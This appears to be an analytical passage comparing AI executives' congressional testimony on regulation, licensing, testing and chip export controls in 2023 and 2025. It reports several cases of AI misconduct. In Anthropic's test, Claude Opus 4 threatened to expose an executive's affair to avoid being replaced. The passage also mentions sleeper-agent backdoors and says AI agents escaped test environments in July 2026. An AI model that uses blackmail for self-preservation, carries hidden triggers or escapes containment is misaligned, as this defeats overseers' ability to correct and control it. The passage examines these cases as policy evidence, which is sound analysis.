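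- Independent experts, and not only the company or the agency, would audit whether a model met the standards.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such an agency. "I love my current job," he replied.

Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed Altman on where the threshold would lie. Altman said it would be easiest to base it on the computing power used to train a model, although regulators would have to keep adjusting it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to base it on what a model could do. With some reluctance, he gave two examples: a model that could manipulate people's behavior or beliefs, and one that could help create new biological agents.

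Altman had asked for licenses both to develop and to release models, and he preferred a threshold based on a model's abilities. Such a threshold could work for a license to release a model, but it would be harder to apply to a license to develop one, a difficulty that nobody raised. A developer knows in advance how much computing power it plans to use, but it may not know what a model can do until it has trained it.

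He wanted lighter regulation for smaller companies, independent researchers and open-source projects. He told Ossoff that they might still need some rules, and later told Peter Welch of Vermont that "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model". But he said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

Altman also wanted international standards and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He thought the United States could get other countries to adopt them because so much of the AI chip supply depended on American companies. He admitted that the idea sounded naive.

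The proposal was more specific than anything OpenAI had put to Congress before, and he made it under oath. By 2025, however, he told senators that he opposed government approval before release. OpenAI was also lobbying in 2023 for lighter obligations under the European Union's AI Act.

### Amodei's three time horizons

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, testified on July 25 alongside Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Four days earlier, seven AI companies including Anthropic had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Amodei (2023) began *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* by asking why his company would build something he considered so dangerous. He answered that the benefits could be profound, that giving up the technology would hand it to adversaries, and that the best defenses against powerful AI often needed powerful AI. The last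 point, which also justifies Anthropic's existence, is hard to test.

He next argued that legislators should write rules for the technology that would exist in two or three years. He estimated an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every year. Together, these rates give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. Brockman had used a trend in much the same way in 2018 but had declined to say what it would lead to.

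Amodei made predictions, and he sorted the risks by date:

| Horizon | Risks |
|---|---|
| Short term: present or imminent | Privacy, copyright, bias, factual errors, misinformation and propaganda |
| Medium term: two to three years | Misuse for large-scale destruction, especially through biology; shifts in the balance of power between nations |
| Long term: no date | Autonomous systems that people struggle to control, up to a threat to humanity as a whole |

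Employment didn't fit any one row, he wrote, because it would probably take a different form in each period.

He said that the long-term risks might sound like science fiction but were "at least potentially real", and he had signed a public statement on them with other chief executives. Yet he thought they were too abstract to legislate on directly, and suggested that governments practice on nearer dangers first. He most wanted the senators to focus on medium-term risks. Putting these first probably made his testimony more persuasive, because legislators who doubted that machines could threaten humanity could still support testing AI systems for weapons knowledge, and those tests might later be extended to long-term risks.

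### The claim about biological weapons

Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could help someone misuse biology. Amodei argued that some stages of making a biological weapon required knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks", which had kept most people from making one. He said current models could supply some of that knowledge, though "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that models would "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years, so that many more people could carry out a large attack.

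In writing, he said this would happen if developers and governments did not put suitable safeguards in place. He left that condition out of his opening remarks, so they sounded more like a plain forecast. By the end of the hearing, he was telling Hawley to focus on 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", and said that without restraints by then "we're gonna have a really bad time", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the July hearing.

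He gave little evidence. He said he would describe the findings only at "a very coarse level of detail", and offered senators a private briefing. He did not say how many experts took part, which steps they examined or how often the models were right. He also did not compare people using a model with people using only a search engine and a library, which would show how much danger a model adds. And he did not explain how models trained largely on public text had gained knowledge that a search could not find, though they might have pieced it together from scattered sources.

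Amodei had good reason to be vague, since a detailed account could have helped an attacker. He added that officials whom Anthropic had briefed all found the results "disquieting", and that Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March. But the public record contains Anthropic's summary of its own study and an extrapolation from it. This evidence supports the modest claim about what models could do in 2023 better than the claim about 2025.

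Amodei said that AI could already help with some steps of building a biological weapon, though not reliably. The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) instead reported him as saying that AI was not yet capable of helping to build one.

Anthropic had responded by training its models to be less likely to answer dangerous questions about biology and by building systems to catch users who broke its rules. It was also testing a way to warn other developers about such risks. Amodei did not think this was enough, because a careless or hostile group could build its own model, steal one from a company's servers or adapt one that anybody could download.

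### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's first request was to secure the supply chain, including the machines that make chips, the chips themselves, and the finished models on company servers. He wanted to keep all of these from hostile groups and said the law should hold frontier developers, including Anthropic, to strict cybersecurity standards. When Hawley asked about banning components made in China, Amodei said he didn't know much about that and was more worried about American technology ending up in the wrong places. But he agreed that the world's dependence on Taiwan for chips was dangerous. He said new American factories would take perhaps five to seven years, while the frightening uses of AI might be two or three years away.

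Amodei next asked for required testing and auditing. He compared AI models to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed. Companies would test new models at regular checkpoints during training and before release, with outside experts and government specialists taking part. The tests would prioritize biological, cyber and radiological dangers. Others could cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright, or measure whether a system could escape control. The White House commitments already included some testing, but Amodei wanted a law that applied to every developer and barred models that failed.

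He wrote that strict standards might bring "a substantial slowdown in AI development" because developers found it so hard to control their systems, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Altman had not raised this possibility in his prepared statement.

Finally, Amodei asked for funding for measurement through NIST and a proposed national facility that would give researchers computing power. Brockman and Clark had wanted measurement mainly to inform officials, but Amodei wanted it because a testing requirement would be useless if nobody knew how to write the tests. He told Blumenthal that without good measurement any regulation would be "a rubber stamp". Blumenthal mentioned that another company had reportedly used graduate students for tests like the ones Anthropic ran with leading experts. Amodei declined to criticize competitors but agreed that the law should require expertise.

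He presented the three requests as a package. He said supply chain controls would give the United States "enough breathing room" to impose strict rules at home without losing its lead, and measurement would make those rules meaningful.

Amodei proposed keeping a model off the market until it passed a government-backed test, which in practice is not very different from licensing, though he never called it that. He disagreed with Altman more over institutions. Altman, Russell and Bengio wanted a new agency, while Amodei said he was "very agnostic" about whether to create one or give existing agencies more authority, as long as it happened fast.

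He agreed to several other ideas that senators proposed. He supported a power to recall models that turned out to be unsafe, because tests would probably miss something "at least once". He also supported requiring companies to report serious failures, and a legal requirement to label AI-generated content. Asked about AutoGPT, a program that used chatbots to take actions on the internet, he said such systems weren't very effective yet but "may be a taste of the future".

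### IBM and regulation by use

IBM opposed regulating AI models themselves and wanted Congress to write rules for particular uses instead. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, testified beside Altman in May and argued for this approach, which IBM calls precision regulation. She said that AI was "just a tool" and that a tool can serve different purposes.

Montgomery wanted the strictest rules for the uses of AI that could do people the most harm, and clear definitions of those uses. She said people should always know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to reach a human. For high-risk uses, she wanted companies to be required to assess the effects of their systems, including bias, and attest that they had done so. In her view, this would regulate AI where "technology meets society". She pointed to the EU's planned AI Act, which sorted uses by risk, as a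 similar approach.

IBM's plan to regulate AI by use had appeal because a model that drafts emails can also screen job applicants, and only the screening needs a check for discrimination. The plan also suited IBM, which sold AI to businesses and had no popular chatbot of its own. Much of the burden would fall on whoever put a system to a risky use.

Hirono identified a weakness in regulating AI by use. Someone can ask the same chatbot for a joke or for help with election fraud, and she didn't see how regulators could tell the two apart in advance. The objection is even stronger for Altman's example of a model that can help design a biological agent, because by the time a regulator can observe that use, it is too late to regulate it.

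Montgomery changed parts of her position under questioning. Graham asked whether AI needed its own agency, and she said "I don't think so". When asked about licenses for AI tools, she answered "some of them potentially, yes". She later said "Oh, absolutely" when Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, in addition to existing regulators.

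### Microsoft, Nvidia and control of the technology

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified on September 12, after Blumenthal and Hawley had published an outline for a law. The outline included licenses for companies developing high-risk AI and an independent body to oversee them. Smith called it "a very strong and positive step" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2025). Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so its support for licensing was not entirely independent of Altman's.

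Smith's position combined elements of Altman's and IBM's. He wanted to license both the most advanced models and the riskiest uses. "You can't drive a car until you get a license," he told Blumenthal, and he thought a company should likewise need one to release such a model or application. But he warned against sending everything through a single agency. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, should keep approving drugs and would need to learn how to assess AI.

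Smith also proposed requiring safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid, the water supply or a city's self-driving cars. A brake would let people stop the system if it went wrong, much as a circuit breaker cuts the power in a house. It could help even if testing before release had missed a problem. Smith didn't say how a brake would work if the system resisted or if stopping it caused damage.

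William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, which designed most of the chips used for advanced AI, was much less worried. He told the subcommittee that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality". He described an AI system as a program that takes an input and produces an output, and said it could do harm only if someone connected that output to something harmful. For critical applications, he recommended keeping a person between the system and what it controls. This advice is sensible, but it works only if developers follow it. They have since deliberately connected models to email, software and bank cards, and in July 2026 AI agents escaped from test environments.

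Dally also said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because researchers had published the algorithms, anyone could copy the software across the world, and many models were free to download. He argued that no country or company controlled a chokepoint, so safety rules would work only with international cooperation. But he accepted stricter licensing and certification for AI services in high-risk sectors, a position close to IBM's.

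Dally contradicted Altman and Amodei on chokepoints. Both had told the subcommittee that advanced chips were scarce and hard to make, and that the United States could use this to influence who built the most powerful systems. The disagreement arose partly because Dally was talking about software, which nobody can recall once it is published, while they were talking about chips, which a government can stop from being shipped. Dally's argument would also have counted against new limits on chip sales, and Nvidia had more to lose from such limits than anyone.

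Woodrow Hartzog, a Boston University law professor who testified alongside company representatives, thought the companies' agenda was too narrow. He called audits, transparency and ethical principles "half measures" that industry could turn into box-checking. He said lawmakers should regulate how companies design AI systems and sometimes ask whether a system should exist. He also wanted bans on some uses, such as emotion recognition and predictive policing, and none of the developers had proposed a similar list.

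### Open models

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for open models before the Senate Intelligence Committee on September 19, though he did not claim that every model should be open. Meta had released its Llama 2 model for download that July. LeCun argued that sharing papers, code and trained models had helped make the United States a leader in AI. He said that if developers built on a common open model, more people could find and fix its weaknesses, and small companies and universities could use technology they couldn't afford to build. He thought this openness would also help democracies advance faster than their adversaries.

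In July, senators on the Judiciary subcommittee had already heard the case against releasing models openly. Amodei said that a company running a model on its own servers can change the model's behavior or cut off a user who misuses it, but once the company releases the model for anyone to copy, "it's entirely out of your hands". Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award in computing with LeCun, said that adapting a released model to a harmful task costs very little compared with training one. Russell thought companies that released dangerous models should perhaps be liable, as a company would be if it sold enriched uranium in supermarkets.

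LeCun's comparison with ordinary software holds only in part. When volunteers find a flaw in an open-source program, its developers publish a fix and most users install it. An attacker who has downloaded a model can keep the old version and strip out its safeguards. But open models let outsiders examine what a company has built without its permission, and they make it harder for a few firms to control the technology. Amodei himself pointed out that thieves could take closed models too.

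Meta and Anthropic disagreed less than the uranium comparison suggests. Amodei said that open source was good for most of science, that small and medium models posed no serious danger, and that even the largest open models so far carried "relatively limited" risks. He was concerned about the models developers would release in two or three years. He and LeCun differed mostly over how dangerous those models would be and whether openness would help society cope with them. Each company favored the kind of release that matched its own business.

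### Whether licensing would protect incumbents

Several people in the hearing room suspected that licenses would benefit the companies asking for them. In May, Welch asked the witnesses what dangers a new agency would bring. Altman said it could slow American companies so much that China or someone else moved ahead, and that it could impose costs that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus then raised the problem of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to govern. He warned of rules that accomplished little except to "keep out the little players".

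Altman's answer, the exemption for smaller firms and open projects, deals with part of the problem. A start-up building a customer-service tool would not need a license, but one trying to build a rival to GPT-4 would, and it would have to meet standards that the leading companies had probably helped to write. An open-source project would also lose its exemption once its models became capable enough.

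Booker asked Altman whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the technology. Altman expected that only a few companies would be able to afford to build the most advanced models. He saw "benefits and danger" in this, one benefit being that regulators would have fewer companies to watch. Later he said there should be "incredible scrutiny on us" and on OpenAI's competitors. He argued that OpenAI was already spreading the technology's benefits by letting thousands of other businesses build on its models. Booker was not convinced, because those businesses would still depend on OpenAI, which could change its prices or terms.

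Altman had earlier told Kennedy that he owned no shares in OpenAI and that it paid him only enough to qualify for health insurance. That removed one obvious personal financial motive, but OpenAI's investors and employees could still profit, up to a cap.

Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured" and proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue the company. Altman seemed to think that people could already do so, and said clearer laws would be good. Marcus objected that lawsuits could take a decade and wouldn't address harms such as mass misinformation. In July Blumenthal also described private lawsuits as a check on captured agencies, asked the witnesses to support them, and noted for the record that the witnesses nodded.

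Blumenthal was at least as worried that an agency would be too weak to do its job. Unless it had enough money and scientific expertise, he told the May witnesses, "you guys will run circles around 'em". In July, Russell said he had seen estimates that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into start-ups working toward AGI, and that no government agency could match that.

Hawley also pressed Amodei on Anthropic's ownership. Google had reportedly invested $300 million for at least a tenth of the company, and Amodei agreed that this sounded broadly correct. He said Google had no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about computing hardware. Hawley asked whether Google might build Anthropic's model into its search engine, and Amodei said only that this wasn't happening at present. When Hawley asked about a handful of companies controlling AI, Amodei instead described how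 Anthropic trained its model to behave well.

### The grid marks

The table covers Altman and Amodei and separates their prepared statements from their opening remarks and answers at the hearing. It leaves out the written answers Altman later gave to four senators.

| Risk | Altman, prepared | Altman, at hearing | Amodei, prepared | Amodei, at hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Absent | Named (asked) | Named | Named |
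| Disinformation and impersonation | Named | Proposal (asked) | Named | Named; proposal (asked) |
| Job loss | Named | Named (asked) | Named | Absent |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | Named | Proposal (asked) | Proposal | Proposal |
| Misalignment and loss of control | Named | Proposal (asked) | Proposal | Named; proposal (asked) |
| Harm to users, especially children | Named | Proposal (asked) | Named | Absent |
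| Use of personal data and copyrighted work | Named | Proposal (asked) | Named | Named |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Named (asked) | Absent | Absent |
| Losing the technological lead to a rival state | Absent | Named (asked) | Proposal | Proposal |

Altman's higher marks all come from his answers to senators. He arrived with a licensing proposal but had not linked it in writing to any particular danger, and he explained what the licenses were for only when Kennedy and Ossoff questioned him. Amodei's prepared statement linked his proposals to weapons, loss of control and competition with other countries.

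Some marks are debatable. Altman's prepared statement is marked "named" for loss of control only because of the sentence about testing GPT-4's autonomy. His mark for bias is based on an answer to Alex Padilla of California about how well OpenAI's models worked in languages other than English. His proposal on harm to users was a brief suggestion that regulators set requirements for how chatbots respond to questions where their answers could influence people, including children. A more generous reader might also give him the higher mark for jobs, because he mentioned unemployment insurance.

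Smith is not in the table, but his opening remarks in September would get the higher mark for loss of control because of the safety brakes. He spent much longer talking about children, after Hawley asked why Microsoft let 13-year-olds use its Bing chatbot, which had urged a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. Smith said Microsoft had fixed the problem the next day and could learn from real users. Hawley replied that he did not want 13-year-olds to be the company's "guinea pig". Smith would not commit to raising the minimum age.

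## The 2025 hearings on competition with China

At three hearings in 2025, AI developers testified to Congress about competition with China. OpenAI and Microsoft appeared at the first, in May, and Anthropic at the other two, in June and December. All three companies wanted the United States to stay ahead. To that end, OpenAI and Microsoft argued for light regulation, while Anthropic argued for restrictions on chip sales to China and government testing of AI models.

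### What OpenAI and Microsoft wanted

Ted Cruz, who had chaired OpenAI's first hearing in 2016, was chairing the full Senate Commerce Committee when Altman testified on May 8, 2025, his first appearance before Congress in two years. In the committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz credits the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s with much of America's later growth and warns against "the command and control policies of Europe". All four witnesses were technology executives: Altman, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. None of the other witnesses challenged Altman as Gary Marcus had in 2023, and Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers facing him as "largely friendly and deferential".

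Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office. Brockman had told Cruz in 2016 that it was probably 10 to 100 years away. Yet Altman wrote less about AGI's dangers than he had in 2023. He said that AGI had to be safe and would create "new risk areas", which was why OpenAI tested its models "relentlessly", but he did not name any of these areas. He expected the good to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude".

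Altman used most of his statement to argue for building more data centers. He wrote that a model's intelligence rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up in intelligence requires multiplying those resources. He argued that investment remains worthwhile because the value of each step to society grows so fast, though he gave no figures for that value. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project, that January.

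At the hearing he asked Congress for faster permits, more electricity, chip production in the United States, easier entry for foreign researchers and freedom to train models on data that foreign rivals could use. He made no specific request in writing.

Smith wanted the government to modernize the electrical grid and help train half a million new electricians over the next decade. He said Microsoft could usually get state and local permits in six to nine months, but a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months. He also asked for more basic research funding, open government data and AI education at every level from school to business school, because he thought the countries that use a technology most widely gain the most from it.

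Smith's third priority was exports. In its last days, the Biden administration had issued a rule limiting the number of advanced chips that many countries, including Switzerland and India, could buy. Smith wanted to drop the caps but keep the rule's security standards for data centers. He argued that the first country to spread its AI would be hard to displace. As a precedent, he pointed to the Chinese company Huawei, which had sold subsidized telecommunications equipment across the developing world before American officials grew alarmed.

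In 2023, Smith supported licenses for advanced models and proposed safety brakes for AI that controls critical infrastructure. His 2025 prepared statement included neither, and the only risk it covered from the comparison grid was losing the technological lead.

### "Disastrous"

In his first round of questions, Cruz said that "standards" was often a code word for regulations. He criticized SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, as "a California DMV for AI model registration". He then asked how much following the EU and creating "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI" would hurt America in the race. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous", according to the Tech Policy Press transcript.

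It was a leading question, since hardly any witness would defend a process described as heavy-handed. Altman could have said that he still favored a lighter kind of approval, but he talked instead about the harm that rules on data, chips and products could do. He said he was nervous about the government setting standards too early and preferred that industry work them out first. Two years earlier he had asked for an agency to license powerful models, which is a form of prior approval. None of the senators asked him why he had changed his position on this central point.

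The summary printed above the transcript makes the change look even larger. It says Altman rejected proposals "requiring AI developers to vet their systems" before release, but Cruz had asked about government approval, not company testing. When John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked about voluntary evaluations by independent experts, Altman called outside testers a critical part of OpenAI's process. He also agreed with Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk.

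Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether self-regulation was enough. "No, I think some policy is good," Altman said, but he added that he had become more afraid of rules going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works." He gave no fuller explanation for this change.

Smith also changed his position. He agreed with Altman and warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels". But at the end of the hearing, he said the federal government should be able to lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews". That is hard to reconcile with his earlier answer unless he meant reviews that could not block a release.

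Altman and Smith both wanted one set of rules for the whole country. Altman told Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming that complying with 50 different sets would be very difficult. Cruz then asked about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, or a ten-year "learning period" in which states could not pass comprehensive AI regulation. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant but that a single light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". Smith liked the idea of giving the country time. Neither said much about what the federal rules should require.

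They based their case against strict rules on the rivalry with China. They argued that a country gains influence when the rest of the world uses its technology, as people already use iPhones and Google. Altman thought America's lead was "not a huge amount of time". He said that if regulators held up American products, people would use a better product from somewhere else. He also wrote that American AI would carry democratic values and that an authoritarian version must not prevail. If these arguments are right, even a rule meant to improve safety makes the world less safe if it slows American companies.

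Altman gave little evidence for the middle step of this argument. His example was Europe, where OpenAI released some new features months late because of regulation, but he did not say that any Europeans had switched to a Chinese product. When asked about DeepSeek, whose app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT in downloads, he called it "not a huge deal". The argument also mostly concerns who builds AI rather than how the AI behaves, though a model that helped someone make a virus would be just as dangerous if it were American.

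### The risks that senators brought back

Altman's 2023 prepared statement mentioned six of the nine risks in the comparison grid, but his 2025 statement mentioned none of those six. Four of them came up at the 2025 hearing because senators asked about them.

Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked whether the internet age had done a good job of protecting children. "I would say not particularly," said Altman, who had recently become a father. He did not want an AI system to be his child's best friend. He said OpenAI wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and children much more protection, but could not reliably tell them apart. He promised that his staff would work with Moreno's on a framework. He then volunteered his most specific warning of the day, which concerned his own product. People were starting to rely on AI for life advice and emotional support, he said. He didn't think this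 was all bad, but said "we have to understand it and watch it very carefully".

Gary Peters of Michigan recalled Altman telling him the year before that AI could affect more than 70% of jobs. Altman did not dispute the figure. He said that society could adapt to a great deal of change over time but that this change might come unusually fast. He proposed releasing AI tools early so that people could get used to them, which OpenAI was already doing, and suggested no government program.

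He told Klobuchar that nobody could stop people from generating deepfakes, because anyone could run the freely available models. He supported limits on distributing them and legal protection for the people they imitate, and wanted the public to learn what to expect. When Jerry Moran of Kansas asked about privacy, he predicted that it would become one of the most important issues in AI, since people tell chatbots more than they told earlier technologies. He answered "of course" when Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked whether algorithms could discriminate.

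Altman did not mention the other two risks in 2025, in writing or in person, though in 2023 he had raised the possibility of models that help create biological agents or copy themselves and escape. He had a chance to do so when John Fetterman of Pennsylvania asked about the "singularity", the idea that AI could begin improving itself and change the world beyond recognition. Altman said that AI tools would help to create their own successors and that people should proceed with "humility and some caution", but he didn't say what they should be cautious about. Smith mentioned pandemics and nuclear weapons only as uses that conditions on chip exports should forbid.

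### Anthropic's case for export controls

Jack Clark testified for Anthropic on June 25 before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He said that America could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because "we have to get safety right" (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*).

He expected AI systems resembling "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by late 2026 or early 2027. He thought people might misuse them, for instance to make biological weapons, or the systems might act in ways their makers never intended. American developers tested for these dangers and added safeguards, he wrote, whereas DeepSeek seemed to intervene mainly to make its models follow party doctrine. So even if the United States took every precaution at home, a careless rival could still endanger it. China needed advanced chips to catch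 up, and the United States could refuse to sell them.

The second half of Clark's plan was for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to check models for threats to national security and for unintended behavior. The tests would give the public confidence in American models and show officials how far behind Chinese models were. Clark also wanted federal agencies, especially the intelligence agencies, to use AI much more. He asked for 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027, and Altman would have agreed with him on energy.

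Clark cited test results to support the comparison with DeepSeek, whereas Amodei had cited none for his 2023 warning about biology. Anthropic put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to DeepSeek's updated R1 model, which refused only four. Two of Anthropic's Claude models refused 13 and 12. This is good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weaker, although the Claude models also did not refuse about half the questions.

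The results are much weaker evidence that DeepSeek's R1 model was more dangerous. On a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, R1 scored about 22 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. R1 beat the latest Claude models on the hardest questions in another test, but Clark called this an exception. In his written answers that September, Clark acknowledged that DeepSeek's models did not have abilities that would create "materially new national security risks", so his case for chip controls depended on what China might build next.

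### The blackmail test

Clark's example of unintended behavior came from his own company. Anthropic had told its most advanced model, Claude Opus 4, to act as an assistant at a fictional firm and had given it access to emails. The emails implied that the firm would soon replace the model and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive left it in place. Clark wrote that models from every major lab behaved similarly in tests and that nobody had seen this outside experiments. He concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China".

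Representative Neal Dunn, whose question in 2018 had led Brockman to explain the boat-racing system, found this disturbing. He asked whether he should worry that his computer might turn on him, and if not, why not. "You shouldn't be worried," Clark replied, because AI companies did this research, published it openly and increasingly worked on it with the government. He suggested worrying about Chinese models instead, since nobody would hear if they behaved this way. The exchange ended with Dunn saying, "I am not sure I feel a lot better" (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

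Dunn had a point, because publishing a problem does not solve it, and Clark had just said that every major lab had this one. Publishing was also voluntary, and so was testing by CAISI. Clark then described "sleeper agents", models that seem normal until a certain word or phrase triggers bad behavior, and said it would take one of Anthropic's teams about a month to check a model for one. His answer was more worrying when Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that do AI research. Clark said you wouldn't want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its own successor. He expected powerful AI within about 18 months, so this could happen soon.

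Still, Clark's answer had some merit. Dunn had asked about his own computer and his banking data, and Anthropic had seen blackmail only in an artificial test built to provoke it. Clark had also brought up the test himself, at a hearing where he could easily have discussed only chips. Altman had volunteered nothing like it in May. Frightening the committee might not have made its members more careful. Representative Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of them, then asked whether too much attention to safety would lose the race.

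Clark could have told Dunn that the behavior posed little danger yet but that nobody knew how to rule it out in stronger systems, which would have been more accurate and not much more alarming. Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, was blunter. He described a second race, toward AI far smarter than people, as "humanity against time", and asked for a classified program to measure the risk of losing control of it. He also suggested narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

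### Whether safety slows things down

Johnson thought safety and speed were in conflict. Clark disagreed, saying, "So far, we do not see there being a tradeoff here." He compared AI to cars, whose makers had won more customers by adding seat belts and airbags. But he seemed to describe a tradeoff when Representative Ro Khanna asked whether some high-risk AI should have to pass outside verification. Clark said the question showed how hard it was to weigh safety against "moving ahead as quickly as possible".

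He told Khanna that it was "too early" for mandatory testing because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, which he hoped they would do within a year. That order is reasonable, but in 2023 Amodei had wanted a law that kept models off the market if they failed, even if it slowed development. By mid-2025, his company was still asking for tests but no longer for a requirement that models pass them.

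Anthropic had therefore softened its position as well, though less visibly than OpenAI, because Clark kept describing the dangers and Altman mostly stopped.

The companies differed more clearly over state laws. Congress was debating a moratorium on state AI regulation that week. Clark told Representative Darin LaHood that the country needed a federal framework, perhaps one requiring transparency from developers. Without one, he said, an accident could lead to extreme overregulation. This resembled Altman's position. But when Seth Moulton of Massachusetts worried about stopping the states before Congress had acted, Clark said the country should "retain optionality to do something at the State level" until a federal framework existed. He gave his short timeline as the reason, whereas Altman had used the speed of AI progress to argue against state laws.

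Members also asked Clark about jobs. He proposed collecting more data from AI companies, modeled on a census survey of how many robot arms manufacturers buy. Khanna asked if he had any other ideas, and Clark said "we have to start with data". He had been giving Congress much the same answer since 2018.

### Written answers on chips

By the time Clark answered the committee's written questions on September 10, the Trump administration had decided to allow exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Clark wrote that he was "very concerned". The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's best chips for training models, but it has a lot of fast memory, which matters when a finished model is answering users or working through a long chain of reasoning. Clark cited an estimate that it was 20% better at these tasks than the H100, which the government did not allow China to buy. He wrote that Chinese firms had ordered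 $16 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter of 2025.

Clark cited evidence that the controls were working. DeepSeek's founder had said that Chinese labs needed up to four times as much computing power to match American results, and DeepSeek had reportedly delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. But Clark also wrote that R1, which DeepSeek developed with the controls in place, had "temporarily narrowed" the American lead from 18 months to six. He thought DeepSeek had probably bought its chips before the government tightened the rules in October 2023. These facts are consistent with his view that controls work after a delay, but also with the view, which Su and Smith had suggested in May, that Chinese engineers learn to manage with less.

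Moulton asked which international norms should govern military AI. Clark said people should stay involved in high-risk decisions, and he recommended export controls to keep America's bargaining position in setting such norms.

### Anthropic before Senate Foreign Relations

On December 2, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made the argument about chips to a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) most wanted senators to remember that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

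He reached this conclusion by elimination. Developers need energy, talent and computing power. In 2024 China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, over ten times what the United States added, and it trained far more scientists and engineers. It lagged meaningfully only in computing power. The best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, he wrote, and manufacturers made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. The word "controllable" matters because Congress has little influence over how many engineers China trains.

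Chhabra called the machines that make chips America's "most durable leverage" in the race. Smugglers can move finished chips and buyers can stockpile them, but a country that gets a full set of machines can keep producing chips for years. He asked the United States and its allies to restrict sales of the machines throughout China. He also urged the administration not to allow exports of the H200, an Nvidia chip more powerful than the H20, and compared looser controls to letting China into the World Trade Organization.

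Chip controls don't stop a Chinese company from renting computing power or using an American model over the internet. Anthropic already refused customers in China, and in September 2025 it had also banned companies anywhere that were majority-owned by Chinese entities. Chhabra wrote that it did this because Chinese firms were getting access through foreign subsidiaries, while Chinese law could still force them to share data with the state. He said Anthropic had put national security ahead of its short-term profits and knew of no other frontier developer with such a rule. He asked the government to consider restrictions across the industry. Anthropic was probably giving up real revenue, but an industry-wide rule would also stop its competitors from taking the customers it had turned away.

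On safety, Chhabra proposed that the United States and its allies agree on voluntary standards for "trusted AI", which would urge developers to test models before release and publish the results. He also described a cyber espionage campaign in which Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude. But he listed "misaligned behavior" among the risks of Chinese models and did not mention the blackmail test, although Clark had said in June that every major lab's models did such things. A senator who read only Chhabra's statement could easily have thought that misalignment was a problem only in Chinese models.

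### What the lead is for

In 2023 Amodei presented chip controls as a way to gain time for strict rules at home. Beall made a similar point in June 2025, saying that the relative speed of the two countries was what counted, so slowing China could make up for some caution at home. This is the best answer to Altman's argument that safety rules would make the US lose the race to China, because it accepts that rules may cause delay and proposes a way to offset it.

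By 2025, Anthropic was asking for a longer lead over China but saying little about how to use it. Clark and Chhabra wanted tight controls on China right away, but in the United States they asked for voluntary testing and, in Clark's case, a transparency framework. A longer lead doesn't make anyone safer if developers use all of it to develop AI faster. Altman and Smith never said how large a lead the United States would need before it could adopt stricter rules.

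Each company also had money at stake. OpenAI and Microsoft were building data centers abroad and wanted foreign customers. Anthropic competed with Chinese developers. Clark told the House committee that frontier companies kept needing more chips than they had planned for, and sales to China could have left fewer for Anthropic. These interests may help explain why each company found its own arguments so persuasive, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

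### The grid marks

Clark's hearing column includes his written answers from September. Smith and Chhabra have marks only for their prepared statements.

| Risk | Altman, prepared | Altman, at hearing | Smith, prepared | Clark, prepared | Clark, hearing and written answers | Chhabra, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Absent | Named (asked) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
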